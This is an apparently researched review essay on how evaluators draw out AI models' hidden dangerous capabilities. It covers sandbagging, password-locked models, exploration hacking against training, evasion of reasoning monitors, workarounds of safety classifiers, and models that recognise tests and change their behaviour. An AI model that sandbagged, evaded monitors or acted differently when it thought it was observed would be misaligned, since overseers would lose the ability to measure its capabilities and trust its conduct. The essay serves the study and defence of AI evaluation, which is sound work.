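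Anthropic concluded that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap, though specialists were still better at spotting technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams, the scores can't show much about the average difference. Every team also had a language-model specialist, so the exercise can't separate the effect of skilled prompting from that of the model. One reading is that skill at using models can partly make up for a lack of subject expertise, which would make the fellows' difficulties less surprising.

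Even skilled users may draw out much less than a model's full ability. Anthropic judges that getting the most scientific help out of models remains "challenging and error-prone", even for expert researchers with substantial experience of using them. Better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of the faults in Mythos 5.1, but it still lacked new ideas.

### When safeguards block the tester

The safeguards on a released model can also stop outside evaluators from testing it at all. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two configurations. Claude Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards, and in the fifth generation Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners.

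When Fable 5 came out in 2026, classifiers screened every prompt before it reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, independent testers who used the model through its programming interface received a refusal when a prompt was flagged. In Anthropic's own applications, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. A tester who missed this could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

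The effect was largest in the fields that matter most for dangerous-capability testing. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored Fable 5 at 93% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks, the model refused about 35% of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

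Scores with the safeguards on are useful because they measure what an ordinary user can get from the model. But an inability argument, in the strict sense Goemans and colleagues gave it, concerns the model without safeguards, which is also what a thief or someone who defeated the classifiers would have. Outsiders can study that version only if the developer lets them.

METR had access to Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days before the model's release. METR says a full time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so this left little room for extensive elicitation. According to METR's findings, which Anthropic published, METR ran three tasks and benchmarks of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. To become more confident about the upper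 limit of the model's abilities, METR also used a source it could not disclose. Outside testing on these terms partly depends on the developer's elicitation, so it is only a partial check on it.

### Whether stronger models are easier or harder to elicit

One prediction is that the elicitation gap will grow for superhuman systems, because testers won't know what to ask for, or what tools and how much time would bring out the model's best performance. The opposite prediction is that the gap will shrink, because a stronger model needs less help. It can choose its own tools, correct its own mistakes and work out what an imprecise request was meant to achieve.

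Several results favour the second prediction. The coaching that greatly helped GPT-5.5 barely helped Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a minimal set-up that showed it only the screen, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from ten separate attempts on all five of their benchmarks, though with only six models the trends are rough. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

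That last result also shows that the gap may now come from limited token budgets. Newer models do better with one long attempt because they can use the extra length, so a tight budget lowers their scores more than it lowers older models' scores. When AISI estimated progress on its cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper. Testers who kept the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

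Yet AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in that suite with only 2.5 million tokens. The elicitation gap on a fixed set of tasks has to close eventually, because better elicitation cannot raise the score of a model that already solves them all. The gap reopens on harder tasks. In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not, and by solving them more reliably. Savings in tokens were less consistent. Evaluators who keep using an old test could easily conclude that elicitation has become a minor problem, when the test is too easy to measure the model's remaining abilities.

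An evaluator can tell that a score is too low for lack of tokens if the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out. AISI is trying to identify the smallest budget at which the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. A tester who has asked the wrong question gets no comparable sign. The evidence on that problem comes from a few biology exercises, and it conflicts. Anthropic's fellows said that Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, but the same system card lists as a weakness that the model extends whatever framing the user supplies, so weak questions produce weak answers.

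How much the tester's questions matter probably depends on the task. To test whether a superhuman model can break into a server, an evaluator needs to state the goal, supply tools and a large budget, and let a program check the result, but doesn't need to know how the attack would work. No program can quickly check the design of a new pathogen, and experts may not recognise a good idea that is unfamiliar, so the first prediction seems more plausible there.

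If the second prediction is right, tests will become more accurate, but models will also become more useful to amateur attackers. Evaluators are currently somewhat better than these attackers at getting results out of models. If a model needs no skilled handling, an amateur could get nearly as much out of it as an evaluator.

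## Sandbagging: models that underperform on purpose

Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms. Bigger budgets and better tools improve the results of a model that is trying, but they may not help when a model is sandbagging. If a model sandbagged on a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer could release it with safeguards meant for a much weaker system.

A developer might train a model to score badly, for instance to get it past a regulator, or a prompt might tell it to. A model might also underperform without being trained or told to, because it has inferred that a high score would lead to retraining or tighter restrictions. This last case is the main worry with superhuman systems. However, researchers mostly study models they have trained or told to sandbag, called "model organisms", because they can then compare the hidden ability with the displayed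 one.

Something close to sandbagging can also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the training used to produce helpful-only models may remove only explicit refusals, leaving a model that complies but underperforms without saying so.

### Whether models do it unprompted

The early evidence dates from 2024. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models could selectively underperform when told to, and could match the performance of less capable systems. Meinke and colleagues then put models in scenarios where a high score was against their interests. Some underperformed without explicit instructions to do so, as Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recount in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*.

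Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested how much prompting newer models need before they sandbag. They gave models biology questions, said that showing high capability would lead to shutdown or retraining, and varied how much the prompt helped them underperform. With the least help, most models answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid spreading harmful information. Those wrong answers distort a test as much as any others, despite their decent motive. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

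In a variant, 12 frontier models had to find the information in files. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as deliberately underperforming to avoid retraining when the files contained the most detail, and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously, and that many reason about their situation without acting on it. Nearly 18% is still a high rate, although the experiment was designed to give the models a motive.

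Other searches have found less. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) put 13 open-weight models in situations that tempted them to misbehave, and none reliably hid its behaviour when it suspected a test. Anthropic reported no sandbagging in its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5, and none for Mythos 5.1. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists one apparent case.

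A model might also behave well because it doubts that the temptation is real. Haroen and colleagues try to remove that doubt by training the model further on made-up documents that treat some claim about its situation as true. To test sandbagging, they prompted Kimi K2.6 to pursue and conceal a hidden goal. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, with a note that the questions stood in for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign it could sabotage research. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions. When it didn't, it was often because it doubted the note. After training on documents that supported the note, it sandbagged on 96%. Without the note, it never sandbagged, either before or after the training.

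An evaluator can therefore detect the behaviour by comparing scores with and without the note, without reading the model's reasoning. But Kimi had been told to have something to hide. Haroen and colleagues say that a null result doesn't rule out sandbagging. If the scores don't differ, the model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may not have believed the documents.

### Signs in the answers

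The simplest way to detect sandbagging is to ask the model about it, but this works badly. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of them and Llama 3.1 8B on six.

A subtler way to detect sandbagging, borrowed from clinical psychology, is to look for scores below chance. Someone who knows nothing about a subject will get about 10% of ten-option questions right by guessing, so someone who scores 2% must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. Psychologists use this to catch patients who fake an impairment. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small open models to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects, as part of an experiment with 24,000 trials. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below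 chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models had mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, did worse by favouring the options in the middle of the list, whatever they contained. Cacioli (2026) moved the options around in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, and the model still chose E about half the time. It scored 72% when the right answer was E and 4% when it was A. An uneven spread of answer letters is therefore an easily checked sign of crude sandbagging, but Cacioli suspects it will be less useful with more sophisticated models. The original idea may still work for large models. One of the small models could avoid right answers when the instruction was precise, scoring as low as 2.4% when told to pick the least likely answer.

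The hardest published test of detection is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless a password appeared in the prompt, and the three benign versions had odd behaviors that did not affect their accuracy. Without being told which was which, a blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity).

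The blue team classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger, and accused all three benign models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, which approximates the exact imitation that Mahran proved undetectable from behaviour. The probes did better than transcripts, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, but the benign models' odd habits also triggered false alarms.

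Jang and colleagues had more success with a monitor that saw only a model's code and a short justification. It reliably distinguished models that were underperforming on purpose from smaller models that scored about as badly. The underperforming models were probably easier to catch because they followed a strategy for doing badly and had not learned to copy a weaker model. Both experiments used too few models to estimate a general catch rate.

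### Reading the reasoning

An evaluator can also search a model's chain of thought for a decision to hold back. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), having an AI review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review caught many cases of cheating, so the reasoning evidently revealed some misbehaviour. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

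Anthropic did something similar, on a smaller scale, for Mythos 5.1. It sampled 500 transcripts from automated biology evaluations of a helpful-only version and 300 from automated cyber evaluations. A grader model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging or of considering it, and none scored above 1 out of 10. One biology transcript scored above 2 for general strangeness because the model had started producing gibberish after a badly formed command.

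The true rate of sandbagging that the grader could recognise is probably below 0.6% in the biology transcripts and 1% in the cyber ones, by the usual rule of thumb for samples with no positive cases. These limits are already tight, so a larger sample would add little. The main uncertainty is how much sandbagging the grader would miss. Testing it on transcripts from a model known to be sandbagging would have given some idea, but Anthropic, which called the audit "lightweight", didn't report doing so.

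The grader's job gets harder as models solve more problems without visible reasoning. METR studied models that used planted clues to answer questions they otherwise couldn't. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor reading that reasoning almost always caught it. So monitoring works best on behaviour too complex for a model to manage without written reasoning. Models may never have needed written reasoning to decide to give a wrong answer, although keeping up a consistent pretence over a long task probably takes more thought.

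Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete harmful side tasks without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. In one set of tests, the model succeeded about as often with extended reasoning off as at maximum effort. In another, it completed the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13% with it on. Anthropic took these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Visible reasoning can also mislead monitors. Cacioli cites a 2025 experiment in which, 16% to 36% of the time, frontier models sandbagged without alerting a monitor of their reasoning.

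One possible replacement is to read the model's internal activity directly. In the same system card, Anthropic describes a tool that translates this activity into text. When an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 reported results from simulations it had never run, the tool's output indicated that its internal activity represented the fact that it hadn't run them. Deliberately giving a wrong answer might leave a similar trace, but the sandbagging audit used only transcripts.

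### Interfering with the model

Evaluators can also try to disrupt the mechanism a model uses to hide an ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to models' weights and measured their scores on multiple-choice tests. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but if the hiding mechanism is more fragile than the ability, a little noise can damage the mechanism first and raise the score. Tice and colleagues found that this increase distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones across several models and datasets.

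Later results are more mixed. Niyigaba and colleagues told four models to underperform on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and compared noise with two forms of training on correct answers. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sandbagging | With noise | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Trained only at selected attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24 | 33 | 65 | 71 |
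| Qwen3 32B | 27 | 56 | 57 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47 | 46 | 60 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 41 | 74 | 77 |

Noise nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3 and did nothing for GPT-OSS. An evaluator who relied on it would have cleared GPT-OSS wrongly.

The last column comes from a method that Niyigaba and colleagues published in autumn 2026. They recorded which attention heads, the components that move information between words, were active together when a model answered honestly and when it sandbagged. Sandbagging weakened the links within groups of heads that normally work together. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered part of the hidden ability and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Training small adjustments at those heads recovered much more.

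Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found an even more compact mechanism in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers encode the intention to sandbag along a single direction in the model's internal state, which a later layer uses to determine the answer. Resetting the value along that direction to its honest level, at a point between those layers, restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy.

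The edit failed on all 15 models that had gone through a more thorough kind of retraining. For those models, Tan and colleagues saved the internal traces left by a password and inserted them while the model answered questions without the password. This restored the full ability, and traces from a wrong password in the same format worked as well as traces from the right one.

These are small models answering school-level science questions, and the single edit requires a recording of the same model answering honestly. An auditor who suspects a new model may not have such a recording. Tan and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work.

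### Training the ability back out

Training has the best record of recovering abilities that a model hides. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, so that researchers can check how much ability is hidden. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on good demonstrations nearly restored these models' peak performance and that poorer demonstrations helped moderately. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) then compared fine-tuning with prompting and other techniques on locked models. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to Jang and colleagues' summary of the result.

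In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full ability of every sandbagger. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes improved benign models as well.

Knowing whether a model was sandbagging or confused by the format is less important in dangerous-capability testing, because evaluators want to know what the model can do. In either case, the score after training is the better measure of that.

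One demonstration can't teach a model virology, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Training makes correct answers more likely by adjusting the weights, and it takes a much smaller adjustment to stop a model from suppressing those answers than to teach it the subject. The single direction that Tan and colleagues found fits this explanation. A hidden ability is usually easy to recover because recovering it, like hiding it, takes only a small change to the weights.

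Training doesn't always recover a hidden capability. Niyigaba and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on a few demonstrations brought two password-locked versions of Mistral to only 28% and 18% accuracy, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought them to 58% and 51%. In the auditing game, training models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging didn't unlock their performance on tasks where they were. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals.

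### When nobody can supply the right answers

Barnett and Thiergart's objection to fine-tuning, that nobody has examples of superhuman skills, applies here too, but a weaker model can still supply flawed demonstrations. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming problems. When the supervising model was moderately weaker than the sandbagger, fine-tuning on its demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden performance. When it was much weaker, they had to add reinforcement learning, in which the sandbagger makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

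Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the models learned to exploit flaws in the grading instead of improving their work. Training on the flawed demonstrations first stopped the models from sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then raised their performance above the level of the demonstrations. This is encouraging for superhuman systems, but The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the experiments used short, single-step tasks and that narrow fine-tuning may have produced unusually superficial sandbagging.

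Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. If a model that could solve a problem never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for a model strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the outcome.

Researchers showed that a model can resist reinforcement learning by training Qwen3 14B to do so. On coding problems, the model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. The strongest version's score in the evaluation setting stayed flat under reinforcement learning. In a biology version, accuracy fell in the evaluation setting and rose elsewhere, even though the training rewarded accuracy. A model that was only prompted to resist recovered within 100 training steps on another coding benchmark, so resistance on this scale took training.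 Resisting was also harder on tasks that gave partial credit, which is useful to test designers.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations removed the underperformance completely, because the model no longer had to find the right answer by itself. The biology model recovered in 10 steps, and the coding models in roughly 80 to 100. The coding demonstrations came from a model less than a third the size of the models being trained, and were filtered to keep the good solutions.

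Training on demonstrations works on a model that won't explore, but someone has to supply the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own attempts, though some of those attempts have to be good. For superhuman hacking, a program can score the attempts, and training on a weaker model's solutions to easier problems might be enough to stop the sandbagging. It is uncertain whether that would carry over to the hardest problems, because training on other tasks worked badly in the auditing game. For a task like designing a new pathogen, evaluators would lack both demonstrations and a reliable score.

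The same difficulty affects safety research done by AI systems. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back effort on work such as security reviews, which a person or a weaker model usually has to judge without knowing the right answer. One good performance isn't enough for that kind of work, and Ryd and colleagues found that models able to tell training from deployment could perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This is less of a problem for capability evaluations, because a strong performance during training already reveals the ability. But an evaluation can still miss the ability if the model recognises that the training is meant to draw it out and underperforms there too.

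## Evaluation awareness: models that recognise a test

A model has to recognise dangerous-capability tests to underperform only on them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval exercise that someone had inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to check its attention.

### How evaluators measure it

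Evaluators can count how often a model mentions tests in its reasoning. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that such counts are only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested.

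Evaluators can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and the best result on agentic transcripts, where a model acts with tools, was 0.95.

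Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 transcripts from current tests and 333 from real use. They wrote 20 questions about where a transcript came from and, for each model, chose up to five that worked best. Scores for 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

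These scores depend on how researchers set up the comparison. Using one fixed set of questions for every model understated awareness by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on which model wrote the "real" transcripts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, so a study that mixes transcripts from several models can rank the judges in the wrong order.

Some models may recognise only the format of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 recognised tests better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training models to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. On prompts where an exam-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and one version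 of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

Format may also have helped the stronger models recognise tests in EvalDetectBench, because its test transcripts are more often short questions and its real ones are more often coding sessions. Recognising a test by its format still counts as recognising it, but testers can remove that cue by rewriting the questions.

A model may also be able to tell what kind of test it is taking. In November 2026, METR published work in which AI agents explored 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task was a honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave). A model with this skill could behave well in alignment tests and try its hardest in capability tests. To hide a dangerous ability, it would need to tell dangerous-capability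 tests from ordinary ones, which METR's comparison doesn't measure.

### Recognition that models don't mention

Researchers can look for awareness in a model's internal activity when its answers don't show any. After Nayan and colleagues rewrote test questions, models did worse than chance at saying whether they were being tested, yet probes of their internal activity still separated test from non-test contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. The models' internal activity therefore contained this information, but a probe can't establish that they were using it.

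Anthropic applied its tool for translating internal activity into text to an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months of fictional time talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It handled this well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but the translations described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model briefly considered in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a roleplay or a test, but only much later.

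Flagged transcripts can't show how common this is. Anthropic has since published rates for a broader set of audit transcripts, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. The objection is fair, because the rate alone doesn't show whether the model took more care or less when it recognised a test, and those would be very different problems.

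OpenAI has found a similar trend. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so counting how often a model says it is being tested may become less reliable. The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons why observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

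### When recognition changes the result

Evaluation awareness directly undermines propensity tests, which are supposed to show what a model does when it believes its actions are real. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test provides no such evidence. Capability tests, like school exams, can still work when the test-taker knows it's a test. Recognition spoils them only if the model then refuses, tries less hard or cheats.

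Recognising a test can have a large effect on a model's propensity to misbehave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

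Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project that places honeypots in real codebases, tested models that had been given conflicting goals. Awareness usually suppressed scheming, but some models schemed despite recognising the test. Anthropic's translations of Mythos 5.1's activity include cases in which the model represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

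A model's behaviour in a safety test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where a model working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise respect.

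This effect can influence dangerous-capability tests by making models refuse tasks. In some of the tasks it gave GPT-5, METR planted fake labels describing the type of evaluation or the behaviour the testers wanted. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes METR's finding that GPT-5 refused more often when the label indicated dangerous cyber capabilities or said that refusal was the desired behaviour. METR considered the labels somewhat unconvincing, and the model rarely mentioned their influence in its final output.

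A similar pattern appears in the reasoning of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the model 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they provoked the most remarks about testing. They sorted the runs by what the model wrote about the user's purpose.

| What the model wrote that the user was testing | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
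|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The difference remained when Zhuang and Aranguri compared runs on the same prompts, which controls for the possibility that more blatant requests produce both more suspicion and more refusals. The model complied 57% of the time when it suspected a test of ability and 25% when it suspected a test of safety. They also inserted such suspicions into the model's reasoning to test whether the suspicions caused the difference. The insertions shifted compliance, but the paper's statements about the direction contradict each other, so the comparison within prompts is firmer evidence.

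Models can also become more cautious when told that a situation is real. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Any sign that someone cares about the answer may make a model more careful.

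Refusals are visible, and testers can rerun the task on a helpful-only model. Low effort is harder to spot, but testers can look for it by changing a task's stated purpose and comparing the scores, as Haroen and colleagues did to check for sandbagging.

A model also has to recognise tests very reliably to hide an ability completely. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task and holds back whenever it recognises a test, but fails to recognise one test in five. In 20 independent tests, the chance that it misses at least one is about 99%, and a single success is enough to show the ability. This calculation fails if all 20 tests share the same giveaway, or if the model holds back whenever it is unsure. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a model that behaves as if it were in a test until it has positive evidence of real use. Such a model would hide the ability even in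 tests that it had no particular reason to suspect.

### Making tests more realistic

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues that reveal a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They started from Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and computer systems that another model deals with. On its own, the simulating model often invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake replies. The researchers therefore reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and copied its tools and its way of managing information.

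To measure how realistic the new simulation was, they ran it on summaries of real coding tasks from their own institute. Models then compared the results with records of the original work and tried to pick out the simulated version. Most did no better than chance. The most accurate, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

That success applied only to ordinary tasks. When Souly and colleagues ran their sabotage scenarios in the same simulation, every model they checked still found them more test-like than real use. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of scenarios when it could reason first, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot did so in 17.1%. The task still revealed the test, even though the environment had become convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result for open-weight models, whose awareness depended more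 on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

Souly and colleagues argue that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the test still predicts the model's behaviour in real use if the same task would arouse the same suspicion there. This argument works for tasks that people actually give to models, but many dangerous tasks are too rare for anyone to know how a model would react to a real one.

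Evaluators can replay real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.4 the openings of past conversations and had it write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast the model's behaviour after release, then compared the forecasts with how it actually behaved. When the rate of an unwanted behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline that used deliberately difficult prompts. On measures of evaluation awareness, the replayed conversations were also much closer to real traffic than traditional tests were.

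Tool use is the hardest case to replay, because the files and servers from the original conversation may no longer exist. The researchers had another model generate the missing tool responses, and a flaw in one of these could reveal the simulation. Replay is also a poor way to find the limits of an ability, because it only tests what users happened to ask for, and very few will have asked for something like a complete attack on a power grid.

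### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Testers who have access to a model's internals can try to suppress its evaluation awareness. Hua and colleagues published a method for this in 2025. As Zhuang and Aranguri describe it, researchers take the difference between the model's internal activity under instructions that describe a test and its activity under instructions that describe real use. They average 16 such differences to get a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal state. Adding the vector while the model runs pushes it towards evaluation awareness, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

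Steering has exposed behaviour that ordinary tests missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers steered it away from recognising the tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

It is less clear which kinds of awareness steering removes. Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3 away from awareness and looked at the runs in which it still mentioned a test. The share that mentioned only a test of its abilities fell from 29% to 19%. The share that mentioned only a test of its safety, which was associated with far more refusals, fell only from 44% to 38%. An overall figure for how much awareness a method suppresses can therefore obscure how little the most important kind has changed.

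Zhuang and Aranguri also cite an experiment in which unrelated steering vectors suppressed awareness as effectively as vectors designed to do so. If that is common, a change in behaviour may come from disturbing the model in general. Nayan and colleagues found a specific effect, since their steering changed behaviour on three tasks and random vectors did not, but they worked mostly on small Gemma models. Testers need to try random and unrelated vectors on each new model before they attribute a change in behaviour to lower awareness.

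Steering is easier to interpret in a capability test. If the score rises, the model had the extra ability, however the steering vector brought it out. If the score falls or stays the same, the vector may have damaged the model's performance.

### Watching real use

Developers can also compare test results with how models behave after release. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, while trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic did not need to simulate a realistic office to find these cases.

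Real use is much less informative about dangerous capabilities, because they show up only when somebody asks for them, and a developer needs to know about them before a terrorist asks. Monitoring can reveal an ability that the tests missed, but months without incident may just mean that no skilled attacker has tried to misuse the model.

### Whether realism can keep pace

Newer models are better than older ones at recognising tests, according to EvalDetectBench, METR's comparison and Anthropic's internal readouts. None of this evidence comes from a broadly superhuman system, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to reverse. Testers can fix a flaw in a simulation only if someone notices it. A superhuman model might spot, for instance, an improbable pattern in the dates of a thousand files that no human tester would think to check. Testers could use another AI system to look for such flaws,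 but it would need to be about as observant as the model being tested.

However, even a more intelligent model couldn't tell from the text alone that it was being tested if the test began with an exact copy of a real conversation. Tests that replay real conversations and ask for a single reply could therefore remain realistic enough indefinitely, even as models improve. Realism is harder to maintain over a long task, because each simulated response could contain a mistake that reveals the test. Using real systems would avoid these mistakes, but testers can't let a model attack a real hospital to measure its capabilities.

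Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test, so that a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it would seldom be sure enough to do so. The idea is speculative, and it targets a model's propensity to misbehave rather than its capabilities. An unsure model might hide a dangerous ability in real use too, but could still reveal it later if it found convincing evidence that a situation was real.

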